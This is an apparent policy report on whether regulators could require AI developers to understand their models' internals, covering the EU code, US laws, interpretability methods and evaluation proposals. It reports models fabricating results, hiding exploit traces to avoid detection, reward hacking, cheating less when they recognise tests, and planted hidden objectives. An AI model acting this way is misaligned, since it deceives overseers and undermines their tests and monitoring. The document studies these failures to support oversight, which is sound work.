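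A developer can find the root cause of a model's behavior without understanding the mechanism behind it. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, after which it also advised people to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A developer that traced such advice to the training data could remove the data, but still would not know why insecure code had made the model recommend murder, or whether other data might have the same effect. The finding would probably satisfy Measure 9.2, because the measure mentions contributing factors such as the inputs and any failed safeguards, but not internal causes.

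### How the Code could become stricter

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, beyond established best practice. If researchers showed that looking inside a model reliably caught deception that ordinary tests missed, the AI Office could argue that an evaluation without it no longer met Measure 3.2. Developers may also have to update their reports when evaluation methods improve materially. The Code could therefore come to require mechanistic evidence without an amendment, much as the FDA defined "adequate and well-controlled" trials more precisely over time.

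This depends on whether the AI Office can judge when a method is ready, and whether it is willing to argue with developers who say it isn't. The experts who led the drafting were worried about the office's ability to judge. In a statement published with the chapter, they called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and better recruitment of technical specialists. They also pointed out that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier research. They had drafted the chapter for about five to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models. If the unit had to read hundreds of reports, it would have less time to question the science in each one.

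The Code also requires developers to tell the office about some changes that make models harder to understand. Under Measure 7.5, they must report material changes in the risks, such as a model's written reasoning becoming less legible to people. The measure does not require them to prevent that loss of legibility.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

US states have passed AI laws ahead of Congress. The Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race and removing regulation it considers burdensome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, but states have continued to legislate. California's SB 53 is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law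 to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
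| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the above, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent audits and transparency reports in the version introduced in July |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
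| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions |

Existing laws and bills ask AI developers to plan, test, report and submit to checks. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them, and to summarise the results when it releases a new model. The developer can base those assessments entirely on behavioural evaluations. It must follow its published framework, so a promise there to examine a model's internals before release would be binding, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise. An audit against the framework would likewise check for this examination only if the developer had promised it.

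The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A developer that discovers such conduct may have to report it, but does not have to look inside the model for deception that its tests have missed. Developers could therefore have a reason not to look, as did the polluters who avoided studying their own chemicals. But public pressure and their own interest in a controllable model also give developers reasons to look, and these may well be stronger.

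The first federal draft was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its definition of a critical safety incident was broader in not requiring actual harm but narrower in leaving out the deception scenario, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes audits and transparency reports as the bill's main requirements. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

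All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's comparison of them mentions no requirement to identify the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation because developers would need approval before releasing a model. Whether this led to any understanding of why models work would depend on what evidence the regulator accepted.

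The SAFE AI Act might do more to encourage understanding, although its most relevant provision does not require an explanation either. That provision would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. As in the worked example earlier, a developer that bore more of the expected harm would have more reason to pay for a study and a repair, but also more reason to avoid creating written evidence of a fault. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

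## How well can developers explain their models today?

Developers can now find many recognisable concepts inside a frontier model, and can sometimes show how those concepts led to a particular answer. But they cannot explain a whole model, or show that a search of its internals would find a dangerous trait if the model had one. A law that required more than today's tests and reports would have to rely on a handful of methods that differ a lot in what they can prove.

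### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activations. To detect dishonesty, for example, researchers might run the model on a thousand honest statements and a thousand dishonest ones, and record the activations at one layer. They then choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the dishonest statements and low for the honest ones, and test the probe on statements they held back.

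If the probe works on those, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about honesty. For instance, if the dishonest examples were also more emotional, the probe may have learned to detect emotion. Researchers also need labelled examples, so they can only probe for something they have already thought of. The main advantage of probes is that they need little enough compute to run on every conversation.

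### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labelled examples. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of text. For each list of activations, h, it computes a strength for each of millions of candidate features, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Each feature has a fixed direction of length one. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. Training minimises this loss:

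‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. The loss adds a penalty for using features, which is the sum of their strengths multiplied by λ, a weight that researchers choose. With λ at 0.1, a description that uses three features with a total strength of 4 and leaves an error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.6. One that uses forty features with a total strength of 12 and leaves an error of 0.05 has a loss of 1.25. Training therefore favours the shorter description, even though it loses more detail.

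A person or another AI model then names each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in the training rewards readable features. A label can also predict when a feature will be active because it describes something correlated with the feature's real role, and such a label may fail on new kinds of text.

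Coverage is another problem. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features with ordinary probes trained directly on the model's activations. The probes did better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

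The comparison favours probes somewhat, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for, and Anthropic still uses them for this. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Still, a developer required to use sparse autoencoders for this task would have built a worse detector, so a regulator should not prescribe a method merely because it looks more like understanding.

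### Steering

Researchers steer a model to test whether a pattern affects what it does, which neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder can show. While the model is running, they add or subtract a multiple of the pattern's direction in the activations, then compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Careful researchers also test a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance may change the output. Amodei gives the example of "Golden Gate Claude", a model in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

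Steering is the best evidence that a pattern has a causal role, but it does not show what the pattern represents. In one experiment, Anthropic steered a model from "even numbers are rewarded" towards "even numbers are penalised", and the model's choices changed. Anthropic took this as evidence that steering had altered the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the pattern could equally be a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since each would respond to steering in the same way.

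### Circuit tracing

To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this is hard with a sparse autoencoder because each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. The resulting circuits are too large to follow. Dunefsky and colleagues instead use a transcoder, which imitates what a layer does to its input rather than reconstructing the layer's state. Researchers can then calculate how strongly one feature feeds into the next.

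The Dallas example earlier used a later version of this idea. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train transcoders that can stand in for the model's layers.
2. Run a prompt through this replacement model and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. Discard the weak connections, then group and name the features that remain.
4. Change those features in the original model and check that its answer changes as predicted.

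The first three steps produce a hypothesis about the replacement model, which could give the same answers as the original while working differently inside. The fourth step would often expose such a difference, because the researchers read the result from the original model. Šekrst and Geld treat this check as the best standard available but note that it only reduces the problem, since the features still belong to the replacement.

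In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues could explain individual answers from a lightweight model for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowing how a model produced the capital of Texas tells developers little about when it will give deceptive answers. Each explanation also took a lot of skilled work, which would be impractical for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

### Turning activations into sentences

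A newer method reduces the human work by having a model write the explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single point in a text and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations.

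The researchers measure what share of the variation between activations the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. They had first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, and this alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A description can therefore score fairly high even if it mostly covers what the model has read and not what it is about to do.

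The method has helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Its descriptions of the model's internal states referred to the foreign language before the model had written any of it, as though the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which prompts translated into English were paired with answers left in the original language. OpenAI also traced its goblins to a cause in training, but without examining the model's internal states.

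The researchers could also test some descriptions by steering the model. In one test, the model was writing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a "rabbit" rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

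However, the descriptions often contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so researchers read the descriptions for themes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the rate by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

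A description can identify something without explaining it, which Šekrst and Geld think is a deeper problem than false details. "The house opposite the bakery" is enough for a postman to find the right house, but not to know who lives there. Similarly, a wrong account of what activations do may still give the reconstructor enough information to find the right ones. They warn that a regulator could mistake a description for testimony, or take the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

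Tests by Bazzani and Mossing give this argument some support. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge things like the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that it could not otherwise report.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description of Qwen's activations could explain a mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark always indicated the right answer, then one in which it indicated a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see if the mark had caused the error. They then had another model guess the cause from the description. Its guesses improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better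 autoencoder helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. That is a serious limitation if explanations are meant to predict what a model will do in a new situation.

### The 2025 auditing game

An auditing game tests whether such methods can find a fault that the game's organizers already know about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, including by exploiting their flaws. Part of the training used invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

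Three teams had access to the model's training data and its weights, which let them examine its internals. All three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

With only four teams, one failure could easily be bad luck. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of access to the model's internals from the effect of access to its training data, because the successful teams had both. They used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the data and tried to provoke revealing answers from the model. A developer can do all of these things, so the result is good evidence that full access helps, but weaker evidence that mechanistic interpretability does.

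Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the training data. This is better evidence that examining a model's internals helps. But it still comes from one model, with a fault that researchers planted. A fault that arises naturally in training might leave fainter traces, or none that current methods can read.

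### What developers report before a release

Much of the published evidence from the internals of frontier models comes from the system cards Anthropic issues with its releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes how such evidence is gathered. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the two diverged. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

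In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run the game. According to the descriptions at those words, the model was inventing the results. In another transcript, the model supported a lonely user over months of simulated time and behaved well throughout. The descriptions called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example", though nobody had mentioned scoring.

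Anthropic found similar patterns in earlier models and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment. That judgement may be right, but the procedure was better suited to explaining suspicious behaviour than to finding hidden faults. Anthropic used transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and took all the activations from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The card does not report how often the procedure would miss a problem. To check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities), Anthropic relied on a lightweight review of 800 transcripts and did not look inside the model.

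Earlier in the year, such evidence had contradicted the impression given by a model's words. Bazzani and Mossing recount that when Mythos Preview removed traces of an exploit it had used, the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals represented those actions as transgressive at the time. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that analysed the June system card, reports that in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where a model might be tempted to exploit the grader, the model's internals showed signs that it was being graded, almost always without any mention in its writing. This affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

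OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the problem differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how someone will grade it. The measure depends on the model writing such thoughts down. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called its approach to misalignment exploratory, and the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 tracks "stealth and situational awareness" as a capability.

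Outside assessors often have less information about a model than its developer does. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research using the model's outputs and some information from Anthropic. That is a sensible way to measure an ability, but it would be a poor way to check a claim about the model's internals.

### Models that recognise tests

Evidence from a model's internals matters most when the model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test. This became a practical concern in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed when researchers were testing it and sometimes told them so. By mid-2026, Anthropic had found that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

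More worryingly, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. An investigator with interpretability tools had reviewed each transcript before the separate judge model scored it. These results come from the November system card, as described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the card gives little information about how the model's choices changed. The audit results would look too good if the model became more careful when it recognised a test, or too bad if it decided nothing was real and became reckless.

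An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on a single task, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task with a less obvious loophole.

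This could make a safety test understate how often a model cheats. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not recognise a test and 7% when it does, and it recognises four tests in ten. The measured rate would be about 23%, a third lower than when it does not recognise a test. If the next model recognised nine tests in ten, the measured rate would fall below 10% even if the model was no more honest.

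Other developers' models also recognise tests. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, because the tests and definitions differ. All such figures may be too low, since no one can check how often models actually recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

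Researchers can use steering to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it distinguishes tests from real use. They find the internal pattern that marks the distinction, suppress it, and run the same tests again. Anthropic describes its experiments of this kind in the system card for Mythos Preview. Šekrst and Geld object that the pattern might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. That matters for a theory of the model's mind, but less for a regulator. If the model cheats more once the pattern is suppressed, its ordinary test results were too favourable, whatever the pattern represents.

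### Has evidence from inside a model changed a release?

Interpretability does not appear to have decided any of Anthropic's major releases in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities (Rathod, 2026, *Claude Mythos*), which are visible in its behaviour. Before Anthropic's own staff could use the model widely, people from several teams, including interpretability, spent 24 hours checking its alignment and found no coherent misaligned goals. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, explains that the check missed the most concerning behaviours, which only emerged later.

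In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its card for Mythos 5.1, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. These incidents were again discovered through the models' behaviour. Anthropic released the model anyway. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the following release, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's borderline risk judgements as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. Without a threshold set in advance, it is hard to say what finding from inside the model would have stopped a release.

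The evidence has been more useful during development, as with the faulty translations that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. A developer can act on a doubtful clue at that stage because it can check the training data, and a wrong clue wastes only a few hours. Blocking a release over the same clue would be much more expensive, and approving a release because no clues were found could be dangerous.

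### How far could the science go?

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic has made real progress since, and its investigators now examine the internals of each new frontier model, though AI does much of the work. But Anthropic has not shown that they find most problems, which would require planting many kinds of fault in many models and measuring what share the investigators find. As of December 2026, the goal looks unachievable by the start of 2027 and doubtful by the end of that year. The five-to-ten-year forecast could still prove right, particularly as AI systems take over more of the research.

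Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic approach. He doubts that researchers will fully reverse-engineer a frontier model or that interpretability alone will reliably detect deception. He wants them to pick problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use the simplest method that works. His team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports this approach. Natural language autoencoders also support it to some extent, because they have helped with real audits even though nobody fully understands how they produce their descriptions. But a method that works on today's tasks may give little warning of when it will stop working.

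Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In 2025 they argued that years of work on features and circuits had produced few practical results, and that the behaviour of such complex systems may not reduce to a mechanism simple enough for a person to understand. They would rather study how a model represents broad concepts such as honesty, and control it at that level. Probes and steering suit this approach well, so they disagree with Nanda mostly about how much detail is worth pursuing.

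In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball thinks we can make models fairly predictable, but that some "fundamental illegibility will remain" even with better tools. He compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer. He also borrows an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, that the only way to know what some systems will do is to run them. Ball quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field, who suggested that most features may be too rare to observe.

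Ball is probably right that no one will ever have a complete explanation of a frontier model, but a law would not need one. Scientists cannot fully explain the human heart, but they know enough about one potassium channel to screen drugs for a fatal side effect. It is harder to know whether a model's dangerous traits have a similarly simple cause. Olah thought the rare features might matter less because they seldom come up, but a rare feature would still matter if it made a model sabotage its monitoring in unusual circumstances.

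### What a regulator could reasonably demand now

A regulator could demand that developers use the methods they have and report what they find, but it could not reasonably demand a full explanation of a model, or proof from the model's internals that it is not deceptive, because no developer could supply either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* considers requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. It warns that these disclosures might not be enough to compare companies' efforts, and that it may be too early for standard measures.

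The weaknesses in recent system cards suggest that, to produce a useful report, a developer should examine the final model and include ordinary transcripts chosen at random as well as those its monitoring has flagged. The random sample would have to be large to catch rare behaviour. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. At a rate of one in 10,000, a developer would need to sample about 30,000 completions to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If its method recognised only half the cases, it would need about 60,000.

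Natural language autoencoders require too much compute to apply to every word of long transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text. This worked well for fabrications, which left traces throughout a passage, but badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply. A regulator could let developers screen a large sample with probes that need little compute and examine a smaller sample closely, provided they reported how much each step was likely to miss.

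Developers should also have to measure how much a model's detecting that it is being tested changes its results, by suppressing the internal pattern linked to that detection and repeating the most important tests. This is probably the most valuable demand a regulator could make today, because the experiment is feasible, produces a number, and bears directly on whether the other tests can be trusted. Suppression can disturb a model in other ways, so the developer should also repeat the tests with random changes of the same size for comparison.

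When a developer attributes a serious incident to a cause inside the model, the regulator could ask for an intervention that supports the explanation, as the Sacramento answer supported the account of the Dallas question. A developer that cannot provide one should call the cause a hypothesis. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's activations to check such claims, and the EU's code already provides for that access where appropriate. A finding of concealment inside a model would then be a good reason to delay its release and investigate. A search that finds nothing should count for little until developers have measured how often their methods miss deliberately planted faults.

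## What test could show that a developer understands its model?

No existing test could show that a developer understands a whole frontier model. Some tests could check narrower claims, such as which part of a model produces a certain behaviour, or how often the model will do something. The difficulty remains even if the developer is honest, because it can believe a wrong explanation.

### Hubinger's proposal

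In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed that evaluators judge the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model it trained and why training produced that model.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger separates what a model could do if it tried from what it would actually try to do. He thinks behavioural tests work fairly well for the first, because testers can train the model on a task before measuring its ability, which makes it hard for the model to hold back. The same method can't reveal what a model would choose to do, because a model that only pretends to be well behaved already gets a perfect score.

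More realistic tests may not solve this. Hubinger borrows an example from the researcher Paul Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could then split into its two prime factors. Suppose a model behaves well until someone shows it the factors. The model can check them by multiplying, but testers cannot produce them and so can never trigger the bad behaviour. A real model is unlikely to use this trigger, but it may well be easier for a model to recognise real use than for testers to imitate it.

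In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two tiny networks with different wiring that respond to any input in exactly the same way after a set delay. Behavioural tests at that delay could never tell the networks apart, but recording a single internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Hubinger would keep behavioural tests and add a test of understanding. He wants it to favour no particular method, because the best techniques will change. It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and become stricter as models become more capable. In a later comment he added that it should cover the worst case, not average performance on a narrow set of prompts. He knew of no test that met these requirements. His second article lists the key assumption behind each kind of evaluation, and puts "???" for understanding-based ones.

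### Causal scrubbing

One candidate was *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research for checking explanations of a model's internals. A researcher states which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. A program then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

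Redwood tried this on a small model that judges whether a string of brackets balances. According to the explanation, some components check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The program could replace those components' activations for "(())" with their activations for "()()", since both strings pass the check. For parts that supposedly did not matter, it could use activations from any string. The model kept 72% of its performance under the full explanation, and 88% and 84% under two less detailed versions, on a scale where random labels would score 0%.

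Hubinger objects that a developer could claim the whole model matters for every behaviour. The program would then have nothing to replace, and the explanation would score 100%. The claim might be true, so a developer could make it honestly while knowing nothing about its model.

A Redwood researcher replied that the group was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. But a regulator would then have to decide how much performance a shorter explanation may lose, and nobody knows what the scores imply for safety. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said he was "pretty confused" about whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some details missing. He also says the group gave up interpretability research because the method showed how incomplete their explanations were.

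The score also depends on the choice of inputs. If every input is recognisably a test, the replacements never remove whatever the model uses to recognise tests, so an explanation that leaves out test recognition could still get a perfect score.

### Auditing games

A regulator could also use auditing games. Its staff would plant faults in some copies of a developer's model, and the developer would investigate the copies without knowing which had faults. Hubinger objects that this measures how good the developer's tools are, not how well the developer understands the model it wants to release. The teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 game would have had to start again on the next model.

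Still, the result helps a regulator interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, and the developer's methods find 80% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. If they are as good at finding faults that arise naturally, and they find nothing in the real model, the chance of a fault falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. But if they find only 30% of natural faults, it falls only to about 7%.

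Measuring a detection rate reliably would also take many games. A developer that found 20 out of 20 planted faults could only be 95% confident that its methods find at least 86% of such faults. To support a claim of 99%, it would have to find about 300 out of 300, and somebody would have to train a model for each fault. Auditing games could therefore produce useful evidence about a method, but the developer would have to combine it with other evidence about the particular model.

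### Predicting the next word

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers predict their model's output without running it. The government would supply hundreds of varied prompts that the developer had not seen, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developer would have to predict the most likely next words and their probabilities, for instance 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". It could use other AI models to help only if it could predict their outputs equally well.

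Turner suggested a limit on the average error in the logarithm of the probabilities, so predictions would not have to be perfect. Suppose the limit is 0.25, which means being off by a factor of about 1.28. A developer that predicts 5% for "unlocked" when the right figure is 4% has an error of ln(5/4), or about 0.22, which is within the limit.

Now suppose the test has 100 prompts, and the developer's error is only 0.1 on 99 of them. On the last prompt, the developer predicts a one in 10,000 chance that the model will start deleting its activity logs, but the real chance is one in ten. That error is ln(1,000), or 6.9. The average error is only 0.17, so the developer passes despite being wrong by a factor of a thousand about the one prompt that matters. Turner suggested giving important prompts more weight. If the last prompt counted 20 times as much as each of the others, the average would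 rise to 1.24 and the developer would fail. But this works only if the government has thought to include that prompt.

The test is also extremely hard. Turner thought that passing it would probably take serious effort even on a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights.

Hubinger doubts that passing would require the right kind of understanding. A developer could get better at predicting the model by studying the web pages it learned to imitate, without learning how the model works. He also sees no reason why skill at predicting ordinary behaviour would carry over to rare, dangerous behaviour. Turner replied that web statistics would improve predictions only up to a point, and that very accurate predictions would require knowledge of the model's circuits. Turner may be right, but a regulator could not rely on this without evidence.

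Turner originally presented the test as sufficient for releasing a powerful model. In June 2023 he withdrew that claim and recommended the test as one of several. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developer's aims. So he ended up disagreeing with Hubinger about that danger as well as the test.

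### Better prediction tests

A regulator could address part of Hubinger's objection by measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this "explanation utility". Two groups predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, but only one is given the explanation. If that group is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. Knowledge of web pages should help both groups equally, so it would not raise the score.

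Some evidence suggests that knowing a mechanism helps predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions that used features with a causal role did better than predictions that ignored causes. This result is encouraging, but getting a fact wrong is very different from hiding a dangerous aim. It also conflicts somewhat with the earlier finding that several ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript for predicting the effects of changes to a prompt.

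The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is working on rare failures more directly. A developer would need about three million runs to be fairly sure of catching a failure that happens once in a million uses. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and approximate how each layer changes the average activations and the relationships between activations.

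For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks had random weights, unlike a frontier model, which has learned from data. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which nobody can write for everything people might ask a chatbot.

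The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as a quantity to estimate. This is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than the next word after a random prompt. But calculating it may not help anyone understand the model. The center's *Competing with sampling* accepts that the explanation behind an estimate could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A regulator that mainly cared about the risk could accept such an estimate if the algorithm that produced it had proved reliable, but it would then be relying on the algorithm rather than on the developer's understanding.

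### Removing training data

Hubinger also suggested a test of whether a developer knows what its model learned from its training data. Outside testers find a failure, and the developer has to fix it by removing data, without adding any. If the developer could add data, it could often suppress the failure by training on examples of better behaviour, without knowing what caused it. To fix the failure by removal alone, it has to find the data responsible.

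The obvious objection is that the developer would have to pay to train the model again without the data, and a commenter pointed out that a frontier developer may barely be able to afford training its model once. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive as he had described it and hoped that someone would find a good approximation. A developer could run the test on a smaller model, but that model might not have the same fault. Barez and colleagues also cover methods for estimating how much particular training data influenced a model, but a regulator would have to check those estimates against some real retraining.

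The test would also need a comparison. If a developer removes a tenth of the data and the failure disappears, the reason may be the amount of data removed rather than its content. The developer should therefore also train a version without a randomly chosen tenth. If the failure disappears only when the developer removes the data it blamed, it has good evidence that it found a cause. It would still not know how that data caused the failure, just as OpenAI did not know the mechanism when it got rid of the goblins.

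### Explaining past failures

Hubinger's least demanding suggestion is to make developers explain every failure after it happens. He thinks this might be enough if AI develops slowly, because a developer that could explain exactly why all its failures occurred would understand a great deal. The EU's code of practice already requires a root cause analysis after serious incidents, though the analysis need not cover the model's internals.

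The main weakness, which Hubinger acknowledges, is that some failures could be impossible to recover from. A developer's record on small failures is also only indirect evidence about a large failure, which might have a different cause. The record covers only failures that somebody noticed, which is a serious gap if the worry is concealment.

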